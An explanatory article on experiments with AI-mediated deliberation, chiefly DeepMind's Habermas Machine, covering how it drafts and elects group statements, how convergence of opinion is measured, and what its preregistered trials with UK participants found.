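# AI-mediated deliberation and the narrowing of disagreement: the experimental evidence

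## What the experiments test and how they measure disagreement

AI-mediated deliberation is the use of language models and other algorithms to help people who disagree discuss an issue and find something they can all accept. The idea comes from deliberative democracy, a school of political thought which holds that citizens should exchange reasons before they decide. Since 2022, researchers have built several kinds of system to do this and tested them on thousands of people, often in small online groups that discuss public policy. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a set of language models from Google DeepMind that drafts statements for a group to endorse. Most of the experiments test whether people's positions are closer together afterwards than before. Researchers measure this in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same group.

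### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

The experiments borrow much of their format from two older institutions. One is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose its members by lot to reflect the population, and the members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. An assembly usually has 50 to 250 members, according to *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?*, a guide from Involve, a British public participation charity. British Columbia held an early assembly in 2004, on electoral reform. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 considered abortion among other issues, and its recommendations led the government to call a referendum.

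Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how an assembly usually runs. Members first hear from and question experts, interest groups and affected people. They then weigh the options in discussions led by trained facilitators and vote on a set of recommendations, often with a minority report for views that failed to win a majority. The public authority has to respond to the recommendations but need not accept them.

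A deliberative poll produces a survey result instead of recommendations. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for the influence of language models on users' opinions, the political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups, let them question experts, and then repeat the survey to measure how the responses differ. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out two limits of the method: participants choose among options others fixed in advance, and the result describes a hypothetical, better-informed public rather than the actual one.

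Both institutions take a lot of time and money. The six citizens' assemblies in the OECD's data averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. Deliberative polls averaged 226 people and 1.6 days. In another chapter of the OECD report, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that about half of the deliberative processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. Budgets run from about €23,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France, according to DemNext's *Before the assembly*, and much of the money pays members for their time and hires facilitators. Ireland's assembly on drug use met six times and cost €1.6 million, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*.

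Conversation takes time, so money alone would not make assemblies large. An hour shared equally gives five people twelve minutes each to speak, but ninety people only forty seconds each. Organisers therefore split participants into small groups, and each group needs someone to run it and someone to report its conclusions to the rest. The Dutch climate assembly that reported in December 2025 brought together 175 people, roughly one in 100,000 residents, over seven weekends (IO+, *Citizens' Climate Assembly*, 2025).

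Fishkin describes a trilemma between political equality, broad inclusion and thoughtful deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to explain the interest in language models. A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but it requires no deliberation. An online forum can be open to everyone and full of argument, but organised interests or the most active users can dominate it. Deliberative polls give each participant an equal voice and time to think, but they leave nearly everybody out. Software that collects votes on short statements could already consult many people at once, but it could do little with the reasons they gave. Language models can write a summary or a proposal from free text, which previously required trained staff. The hope is that this will make large-scale deliberation possible, but most experiments so far have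 used small groups and so have not tested it at that scale.

### Where an algorithm can enter

An algorithm can write for a group or run the group's conversation. In the first role, it acts as a mediator, taking private input from each participant and drafting a text meant to be acceptable to all. The participants don't have to communicate with each other. Professional mediators call a version of this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party alone and then makes a proposal. The Habermas Machine is a mediator in this sense.

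A facilitator takes part in a live discussion and steers it, but does not draft the outcome alone. It may invite a silent member to speak, bring the group back to the question or point out an argument that nobody has answered. It need not contain a language model. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's platform for online deliberative polls, which puts 5 to 12 people in a video room, lets each speak for up to 45 seconds from a visible queue, and moves to the next item when the group votes to.

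A good result for a mediator is weak evidence for a facilitator, and vice versa, because they influence a group differently. Whoever controls a mediator controls the wording the group votes on, and participants learn each other's views largely through the mediator's text. Participants who work with a facilitator hear one another directly, and the facilitator influences who speaks and about what. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explicitly exclude managing live talk from their mediator's task.

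Algorithms can also be used before a group meets, or without a group at all. A chatbot can talk with one person at a time, asking for reasons and raising objections, to prepare them for a discussion or help them reconsider their views alone. Polis, an online consultation platform, collects short statements from participants, records who agrees with each one, and finds clusters of people who vote alike. Other algorithms decide what people see. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, displays notes rated helpful by users who usually disagree, an approach known as bridging-based ranking.

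### The outcome measures

Experiments with a mediator usually begin by measuring endorsement, a participant's rating of how far they agree with a group statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They asked participants "do you personally agree with this statement?" and asked separately about the quality of the argument, since a person can think a statement is well argued and still disagree with it.

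A mediator's statement can receive high endorsement without anyone changing their opinion. For example, members of a group split over lowering the voting age to 16 could all endorse a statement that they disagree about the age but all want schools to teach more about elections. To detect changes of opinion, researchers use position ratings, in which participants rate their agreement with the same proposition, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after deliberation, regardless of what the mediator writes.

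To combine individual position ratings into a figure for the group, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues use a group agreement index, the difference in percentage points between the shares of the group on the two sides of the proposition. If 80% agree and 20% disagree, the index is 60. An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one scores 100. Neutral members still count towards the size of the group, so four people in favour and one neutral give 80. The index depends only on which side each person is on, so strong agreement counts the same as mild agreement. It also moves in large steps in a group of five. If one of two opponents joins the three supporters, the index rises by 40 points.

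Variance takes account of distance. To compute it, one takes the difference between each rating and the group's average, squares the differences, adds them up, and divides by the number of people minus one:

s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

Here yᵢ is one person's rating, ȳ is the average rating and n is the number of people. The variance equals half the average squared gap between two group members' ratings, so it is a fair measure of how much people disagree. Goyal and colleagues report the percentage change in variance from the first survey to the second.

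Members of the invented group below rate the statement "The voting age should be 16" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 |
| Ella | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Group agreement index | 20 | 60 |
| Variance | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The index has tripled because Ben has changed sides. The variance has more than doubled because Ana has moved one step down while Dev and Ella have moved one step up. Ana is now four points from two of the other members, whereas no two members were more than two points apart before the discussion. Variance can also fall while the index stays the same. If a group starts at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 7 and ends at 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, its variance falls from 8.3 to 1.2, but its index remains 20 because nobody has crossed the middle. Which measure is more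 useful depends on what the group has to do next. The first group's discussion has made a majority vote easier, but if the five must live with a compromise, Ana's position is a bigger problem than it was.

Variance has a limitation too, because it doesn't capture the shape of the distribution. A group with four ratings of 3 and four of 5 has the same average (4) and variance as a group with six ratings of 4, one of 2 and one of 6, but the first group is split into two camps, while most of the second is in the middle with one dissenter on each side. Bimodality is the degree to which ratings gather around two separate peaks. Measuring it requires a fairly large sample, since five ratings cannot show much of a shape. Researchers have not settled on one formula for polarization. A review by Bramson and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, lists nine definitions.

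Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, to measure whether participants changed order, which none of these figures shows. They take every pair of participants and check whether the one who agreed more with a proposition before deliberation still agrees more afterwards. If every pair keeps its order, τ is 1, and it falls as more pairs switch. If everyone in a group moves halfway towards the group's average, the variance falls by three quarters but τ stays at 1.

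Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement on issues. Surveys often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate their warmth towards each party or its supporters from 0 to 100. The measure is the gap between the two ratings, so someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 has a gap of 50. The gap can shrink after a friendly conversation in which nobody changes their mind about policy, and it can persist among people on opposite sides who favour the same tax rate. A fall in either affective polarization or disagreement on issues is therefore no evidence of a fall in the other.

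### Control groups and preregistration

A drop in disagreement between two surveys does not show that the discussion caused it, because survey answers vary partly by chance. A person with moderate views may tick 7 one day and 5 another. Some people who give extreme answers in the first survey do so by chance, so as a group, those with extreme answers tend to score closer to the average in the second, an effect called regression to the mean.

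Goyal and colleagues measure movement towards the middle by correlating people's first answers with their subsequent change and reversing the sign, so that positive values indicate movement in that direction. They consider an extreme case in which everyone answers both surveys at random. The change is the second answer minus the first, so it has twice the variance of a single answer, and its covariance with the first answer is the negative of that answer's variance. The measure is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher who saw only that figure might mistake random answers for a strong softening of opinion.

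Random drift in people's positions need not shrink the variance of a whole sample, because some people move towards the middle while others move away from it. It becomes a serious problem when researchers single out extreme individuals or divided groups for analysis. For example, in a group of five with nobody neutral, a three-to-two split gives an index of 20, the lowest value possible. If members then switch sides at random, the index can only stay the same or rise.

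Answering a survey twice also has an effect, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. The first questionnaire can set people thinking, and they may return with more moderate or more settled answers. Control data in *Beyond Polarization*, from two online deliberative polls in 2022 and 2023, show how large this effect can be. The organisers randomly assigned some people to a control group that answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion. The variance of their answers rose on only 2 of 71 questions in the first poll, where the median change was a fall of 6.8%, and on 1 of 44 in the second, where it was a fall of 5.8%. A study without a control group could have attributed a fall of that size to deliberation.

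To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers can randomly assign people to deliberate or not, then compare how disagreement changes in each group. If the control group only fills in surveys, the comparison measures the effect of the whole event, including the briefing material. To learn what a mediator adds, researchers need a control group whose members read each other's opinions without one. To learn whether the mediator has to be a machine, they need a group in which a human does the same job. The analysis also has to account for the influence that people who deliberate together have on one another. Treating five members of one group as independent observations exaggerates the certainty of the result.

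Preregistration limits the choices researchers can make after seeing the data. Before the experiment, they file a dated public plan that names the hypothesis, main outcome, sample size and method of analysis. Without such a plan, a team could measure the index, variance, bimodality, τ and a feeling thermometer, then report whichever one improved. If a system had no effect and these five measures were independent, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one would show an effect would be about 23%. The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Researchers may analyse other outcomes afterwards if they label them exploratory, as Tessler, Bakker and colleagues do when they test whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

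A preregistered plan cannot make up for a missing control group or ensure that the chosen measure is the right one. A team that had preregistered the group agreement index would count the voting-age group as a success, even though Ana ended up further from everyone else than she began.

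## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. It uses one language model to draft statements, a second to predict how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule to pick a winner from the predicted rankings.

### A round of deliberation

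In Tessler, Bakker and colleagues' experiments, groups of up to five people worked through three questions in about an hour. For each question, participants had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. They wrote 65 words on average and typically gave both a position and a reason. The system then produced several group statements. Participants rated their endorsement of each statement and the quality of its argument, and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them.

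Each participant then wrote a short critique of the statement that won this vote, again in private. The system drafted revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and participants rated and ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two votes. Critique and revision could be repeated, but the experiments included only one round. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

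### Drafting candidates and predicting rankings

The drafting model is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on examples that paired a group's opinions, and sometimes its critiques, with a statement that participants had rated as high in quality. The examples came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions. The model reads the question and everyone's opinions, then produces sixteen candidate group statements.

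The second model, called a reward model, is a much smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters. It reads the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate, and outputs a number. A higher number predicts stronger agreement between that participant and the candidate. In the revision stage, the model also reads the participant's critique. The whole group shares one reward model, and its predictions differ between participants because their opinions differ. For five people and sixteen candidates, it produces 80 numbers, which the system converts into one ranking per person.

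The team trained the reward model on the rankings that earlier participants had given. They broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four statements yields six comparisons, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(rⱼ − rᵢ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of two statements for the same person. Equal scores give a 50% probability that the person prefers statement i, a lead of 1 for i gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the choices people made. For example, if a supporter of votes at 16 preferred statement i and the model had given that choice a probability of only 27%, training raises i's score relative to j's for people who write similar opinions. The team also trained the model to predict whether participants had rated a statement's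 quality as high or low.

The formula depends only on the differences between one person's scores. Adding 10 to all of Ana's scores would leave every prediction about her choices unchanged, so a score of 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben does not mean that Ana likes a statement more than Ben does. Ana's scores still rank the statements by her predicted preference, and the voting rule uses only that ranking.

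### The election

The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) shows that the method meets the Condorcet criterion, under which a candidate that beats every other head to head must win. Schulze first proposed the method in 1997, and organisations such as the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation have used it.

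Suppose the reward model predicts these rankings of three candidates for a group of five:

| Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

C beats both A and B by 3 to 2, because the two people who put B first prefer C to A, and the two who put A first prefer C to B. C wins although only one person puts it first. If each person had voted only for their favourite, A and B would have tied and C would have come last. C is a sensible choice for a mediator to make because nobody ranks it last.

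Now suppose the drafting model also produces A*, which is almost identical to A, and everyone ranks it just below A. C beats A* by the same 3 to 2, so C still wins. Other voting rules can give a different result. If each person votes for one favourite, A's two supporters might split between A and A*, and B would win. Under the Borda count, which awards points for position, adding A* helps A instead. With three candidates, first place is worth two points and second place one, and C wins with 6 points to A's 5. With A* on the ballot, first place is worth three points, and A wins with 10 to C's 9.

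Theorists call A and A* clones, meaning candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone does not affect the chances of any candidate outside the set of clones. According to Schulze, his method is a slight modification of a popular earlier rule, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman criticized in 1987 for failing this test. The Habermas Machine needs this property because a language model that answers the same prompt sixteen times is likely to repeat itself.

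However, the guarantee depends on how the statements are ranked, not on how similar their wording is. If the reward model places C between two paraphrases of A for even one participant, the paraphrases are no longer clones. A voting rule also can't add an option that is missing from the ballot. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no mechanism to make the candidates diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates. If all sixteen candidates contain the same compromise, the election only decides how to word it.

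Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose that among nine people, four rank A, B, C, three rank C, A, B and two rank B, C, A. A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then looks at chains of victories and measures each chain's strength by the lowest winning vote count in it. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of 6, more than the 5 votes in C's direct win over A. A also beats B directly with 7 votes, while B's chain back to A, through C, has a strength of only 5, so A wins.

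The same method counts participants' own votes on a shortlist, which Revel and Pénigaud put at four statements. Each shortlisted statement has won a separate simulated election among sixteen candidates, so the reward model has eliminated 60 of 64 drafts before anyone sees them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues call the simulated election fair because every participant's predicted vote has equal weight. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. These people may therefore have less influence on which statements reach the shortlist, even though their own votes on it count equally.

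### The 2022 predecessor

Much of the design comes from a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They wrote 152 questions about British public policy, used Chinchilla to generate thousands more, and recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups to write opinions and rate statements.

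The team had no good group statements to train on, so they first had Chinchilla write some from a prompt alone. Participants rated these, and the team fine-tuned the model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6 out of 7, then repeated the process with new participants. They did not select for agreement at this stage because they wanted the drafts to keep a range of positions for the reward model to choose from.

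One example, picked at random from the divisive questions with three opinions, was about whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones reduced further and better enforced, and the third was mostly content. The model wrote that current limits were appropriate, that enforcement near schools should be stricter, and that people should be educated about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution, which no participant had suggested. The statement kept the first participant's reasons for lowering the limits but left out the proposal to lower them.

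The 2022 system also generated sixteen candidates and scored them with a reward model, but it held no election. It combined the scores with a social welfare function, a formula that rates an outcome for the group as a whole:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much inequality counts against a statement. W is the group's average when α is 0 and the geometric mean when α is 1. As α grows further, W approaches the lowest predicted score, a standard the team associates with the philosopher John Rawls. Suppose one statement has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and another has five 5s. The first has a higher average (6 against 5) but a lower minimum (2 against 5). In the team's test, the choice of α made no reliable difference to participants' average or lowest agreement, so the team could not show that a more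 egalitarian formula helps dissenters.

In more than 70% of comparisons, participants preferred the full system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that had only been prompted. They also preferred the best of three model statements to the best of the other members' opinions in 65% of cases. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the other members were stating their own views, not seeking a compromise. On questions that had split the group, at least one of the system's statements had everyone's agreement 41% of the time.

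To check that the statements were not just generally agreeable, Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the results 0.47 points less than members whose opinions the model had read, but rated their quality about the same. What people wrote therefore affected how well a statement suited them, but the small gap suggests that much of a statement's appeal did not depend on whether the model had read a given person's opinion.

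The 2024 system added the critiques and replaced the welfare function with an election. Tessler, Evans and colleagues explain that averaging scores assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems but don't record how strongly people hold their preferences. If three people slightly prefer X to Y and two find X unacceptable, X still wins by 3 to 2. Losing that information is a serious problem for a system meant to find something everyone can accept, and the written critiques only partly make up for it.

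### Newer and prompted models

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose Google model that they gave only instructions, and found some evidence that their own performed better. In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe this as a comparison of reward models and attribute the result mainly to fine-tuning on people's actual preferences. The 2024 team expected that fine-tuning a larger model would improve results further. The comparison doesn't show how well today's much stronger models would predict rankings from a prompt.

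Other researchers have since built similar systems on different models. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested a version of the Habermas Machine built on Gemma and Llama, two families of openly available models. Raising the number of candidate statements from 1 to 50 did not clearly improve results on an automated measure. With Gemma, the score was 15.54 for one candidate and 15.55 for fifty, where lower is better. In the original experiments, however, Tessler, Evans and colleagues reported that the simulated election raised endorsement more than any other component. The findings are compatible, because the automated measure is not a human rating and an election among drafts helps only if the predicted rankings are accurate.

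*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that delegates more to the models. A prompted AI agent interviews its user, then writes opinions, proposes consensus statements and ranks the candidates on the user's behalf. Leaving the ranking to an agent removes a check that exists in the Habermas Machine, where participants rank the shortlist themselves and can vote down a statement that the reward model wrongly predicted they would like.

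Newer models can also process far more text. The 2022 model could take in only a handful of opinions at once, whereas Tessler, Bakker and colleagues estimate that Gemini 1.5 could take in 1,000. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry that a statement written for so many people might be short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each group, and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time. People could inspect the statements at every stage. But if one person in each group held the same view, that view could disappear at the first stage even though 100 people shared it.

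### What the system leaves out

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed group statement. The training does little to prevent this because it relies on participants' rankings and quality ratings, and participants can rank and rate a false claim highly if they all find it convincing. Citizens' assemblies reduce the risk by having members hear from experts first, but the team's virtual citizens' assembly omitted the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that answers questions from vetted material or a web search. They also warn that such an assistant could be "cooking the books" by silencing minority views.

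Participants do not talk to each other, because the system works by caucus mediation. People may be more candid when they don't have to defend a view in front of others, and nobody needs to know who wrote what. However, participants cannot ask each other what they meant, and the Habermas Machine works only from what they wrote, without asking them to clarify. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask clarifying questions when its predictions are uncertain, or show participants the predictions and let them correct mistakes.

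Private mediation also gives people little chance to build trust or empathy. Tessler, Evans and colleagues think this matters more in resolving a conflict than in agreeing on the text of a document. Even a text everyone endorses may be hard to carry out if the people responsible for doing so do not trust one another.

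## What the Habermas Machine experiments found

In 2023, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues evaluated the Habermas Machine in seven experiments with adults living in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of amateur human mediators by a modest margin. Groups that used it became slightly less divided, while groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not. The often-quoted total of 5,734 participants seems to include the people whose answers trained the models, because the evaluation experiments involved only about 3,100. The team preregistered the sample sizes, exclusion criteria and main analyses for all seven experiments.

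The team wrote 175 questions about British public policy and had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more from these examples. About 5,500 remained after a review for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to draw out different views. The review removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments, so the results come from disputes people could be expected to discuss civilly, although these include immigration and Brexit. Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, and only one experiment used a sample chosen to represent the population.

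### Human mediators

In the comparison with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were amateurs who received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus, worth up to about half their basic pay, when the group preferred what they had written. For each of four questions, the other members saw one statement by their human mediator and one by the Habermas Machine.

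Participants preferred the machine's statement to the amateur human mediator's 56% of the time. A statistical model of the same data estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 57.5% (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 61.4%). The advantage is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly (odds ratio 1.36) and rated their quality higher (odds ratio 1.54). An odds ratio of 1.36 means that if half of participants would rate a human's statement "agree" or better, about 58% would rate the machine's statement that way.

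Some of this advantage came from length, because participants tended to favour longer statements. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, even though the team had tried to get the mediators to write more. The difference in endorsement remained after the team controlled for length. In the main article, the team reports this only for endorsement, not for the rankings behind the 56%.

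Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's position and less like the writer's personal opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's opening summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. The ratings give that claim some support if fairness means keeping the writer's own opinion out, but not if it means representing everyone.

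The comparison had no critique phase, so neither the humans nor the machine could revise a statement in response to objections. A professional mediator would normally make such revisions and ask people what they meant. The experiment therefore shows that the system could write slightly better first drafts than a motivated amateur. In their 2026 paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe human mediators as competitive with the machine in groups of up to five. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, producing a statement in seconds while the humans took several minutes.

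### The value of critiques

The three largest experiments, which the team calls the main cohorts, used the full procedure with critiques. They involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who held 1,047 discussions. In the final choice between the two winning statements, participants preferred the revised one 68% of the time in the first cohort, 64% in the second and 66% in the third.

Participants might have preferred the revised statement simply because they saw it last, or because people tend to value something more after putting effort into it, which psychologists call effort justification. To test this, the team recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as before, but the system used them for only some of the new statements. Participants then rated and ranked both kinds of statement, having put the same effort into each.

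Participants still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, and the difference was significant after the team controlled for length. This is one of the most convincing results in the study, because the only intended difference was whether the system received the critiques. It does not show that the critiques produced a better compromise. They also gave the reward model more text about each person, so the system may simply have become better at predicting how people would rank the statements. The experiment also did not test whether critiques changed anyone's position on the issue.

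The team also used the main cohorts to compare versions of the system with different components and to check that it worked on unfamiliar topics. For this check, they had sorted the questions into 105 clusters by meaning and kept 12 topics out of the fine-tuning. The preference for revised statements and the fall in division appeared in all three cohorts.

### How far groups converged

Participants rated their positions right before the first discussion of a session and right after the last. The table gives the average change in the group agreement index, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. In the opinion-exposure groups, which are the control, people read each other's opinions without a mediator.

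| Cohort | Change in index (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main cohort 1 | +8.6 | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| Main cohort 2 | +9.3 | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Main cohort 3 | +5.9 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Opinion exposure | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |

The average rise in the main cohorts was about eight points. If one person in a group split three to two moves from the minority to the majority, that adds 40 points, so a rise of eight is equivalent to one such move in every five group discussions. With five people in each discussion, that is a net change of one position in 25.

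The same average could come from other kinds of movement. The index rises by 20 points when a neutral member joins the majority or a member of the minority becomes neutral, so two such changes in every five discussions would also give an average rise of eight. The index also records only the net result. If three people joined the majority in some groups while two left it in others, five people would have changed sides, but the total would rise by only 40 points. Because the index does not measure how strongly people hold their views, it could also miss a good deal of softening.

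In the first main cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A group counted as unanimous if all its members were on the same side, even if their ratings differed.

These two results probably overlap a lot. If every newly unanimous group had begun with a four-to-one split, each would have gained 40 points, and together they would have raised the cohort's average by 6.3 points, almost three quarters of the total increase. In that case, the system would mostly have won over lone dissenters and done little for evenly split groups. But some groups may have started from other splits, and a group that went from three-to-two to unanimity would have gained 80 points. Readers cannot tell from the average which of these happened, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to use the system on a deeply divided group.

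The changes might also be temporary. A participant's two ratings were only about an hour apart, so they cannot show whether a new position lasted until the next day.

### What the control group rules out

The opinion-exposure control involved 372 people in 75 groups. They wrote opinions and answered the position surveys like the other participants, but rated each other's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement index did not change significantly, and their difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

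Panel conditioning (the effect of answering a survey twice) and random switching are therefore unlikely explanations, since both should have affected the control groups too. Writing down an opinion and reading a few others was evidently not enough to produce the convergence.

But besides reading a mediator's text, the mediated groups wrote critiques, considered a second set of statements and chose a final version, while the control groups had no critique phase. The mediated groups probably spent longer on each question and had a reason to think about it again. They could also see that the aim was a statement for the whole group, which may have encouraged them to look for agreement. The team recruited the control groups as an additional cohort, without random assignment, so they may have differed from the mediated groups in other ways.

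Trust in the machine might also have contributed. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, and some may have thought it was objective. According to a summary by MINT Lab, *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science* in May 2025 that people's trust in the system may come from misunderstanding design choices such as how it ranks statements. The control could not detect an effect of trust because its participants saw no machine-written statements.

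In an exploratory analysis of the comparison with human mediators, the team found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's. They suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause, whoever does it. The result also weakens the idea that critiques explain the difference from the control, because this experiment had no critique phase either.

It is not a clean test of human mediation, though, because participants in those rounds had also read the machine's statement, even if they liked it less. The team also selected the rounds by their outcome, and groups in which an amateur wrote a winning statement may already have been easier to bring together.

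Another analysis found that the more strongly a participant endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected the initial positions of the rest of their group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement allowed people to shift their perspective. The shift could also have led to the endorsement, since someone who had already begun to accept the others' arguments would be more likely to endorse a statement that contained them.

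A better experiment would randomly assign groups to one of four conditions: the Habermas Machine, a human mediator, the opinions alone, or a plain summary that didn't attempt a compromise. Every condition would have the same number of stages for reading and writing. If the plain summary produced as much convergence as the Habermas Machine, the effort to find a statement that everyone would endorse would not explain the convergence.

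### Majorities and minorities

In the main cohorts, 803 of the 1,047 discussions (77%) began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29–32% of discussions compared with 20–26%, depending on the cohort.

If participants had switched sides at random, majorities would have tended to shrink. When four people support a proposal, one opposes it, and everyone is equally likely to switch, the majority could lose four members but gain only one. The drift towards majorities is therefore probably a real effect of the procedure. It could come from persuasion, since a larger side can offer more arguments, or from a wish to fit in. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and more than half the time they felt they had influenced the outcome. That counts against open pressure,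 but people may conform without noticing.

The group statements moved in the other direction, towards the minority. To measure this, the team used a sentence encoder, a model that converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded a sentence in favour of the proposal and one against it, and drew a line between the two. Every opinion and group statement then received a score for its place along that line. They estimated how much the minority's opinions counted towards each statement's score:

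statement's score ≈ w × minority's score + (1 − w) × majority's score

A simplified version of their calculation places the minority's opinions at 0 on a line and the majority's at 100. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised statements. This puts the first statement at 71 on the line and the revised one at 64. The minority's critiques thus had a measurable effect, but the text remained closer to the majority's opinions.

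Tessler, Bakker and colleagues conclude that the system avoided a "tyranny of the majority". The scores give this claim some support. They correlated with participants' own position ratings at 0.64, and 96% of group statements fell within the range of the opinions they were based on. But a correlation of 0.64 means the scores account for only about 41% of the variation in the ratings. The method also measures only how far a text leans for or against a proposal, so a statement could score near the middle because it contains a careful compromise or because it is too vague to favour either side.

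A revised statement might move people toward the majority's position by giving more space to the minority's concerns, making the majority's policy easier for the minority to accept. The minority would then have gained some influence over the wording but lost members. Whether this is a fair outcome depends on whether the policy changed to meet the minority's concerns or the statement only acknowledged them.

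### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and followed the same procedure as the main cohorts.

The main results held. Participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced participants had, and the group agreement index again rose significantly. This makes it less likely that the earlier results depended on the kind of person who does paid tasks online.

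All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the team could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. In exploratory analyses, they found some evidence of this for five questions. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with each proposition and the strength of the evidence that their ratings had shifted.

| Proposition | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
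| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | below 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | below 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | below 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | below 0.05 |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% | below 0.05 |

Opinion on Brexit did not move. Opposition to universal free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. At a talk in February 2025, Tessler called the shifts small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected, according to The GovLab's account of the event, *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025).

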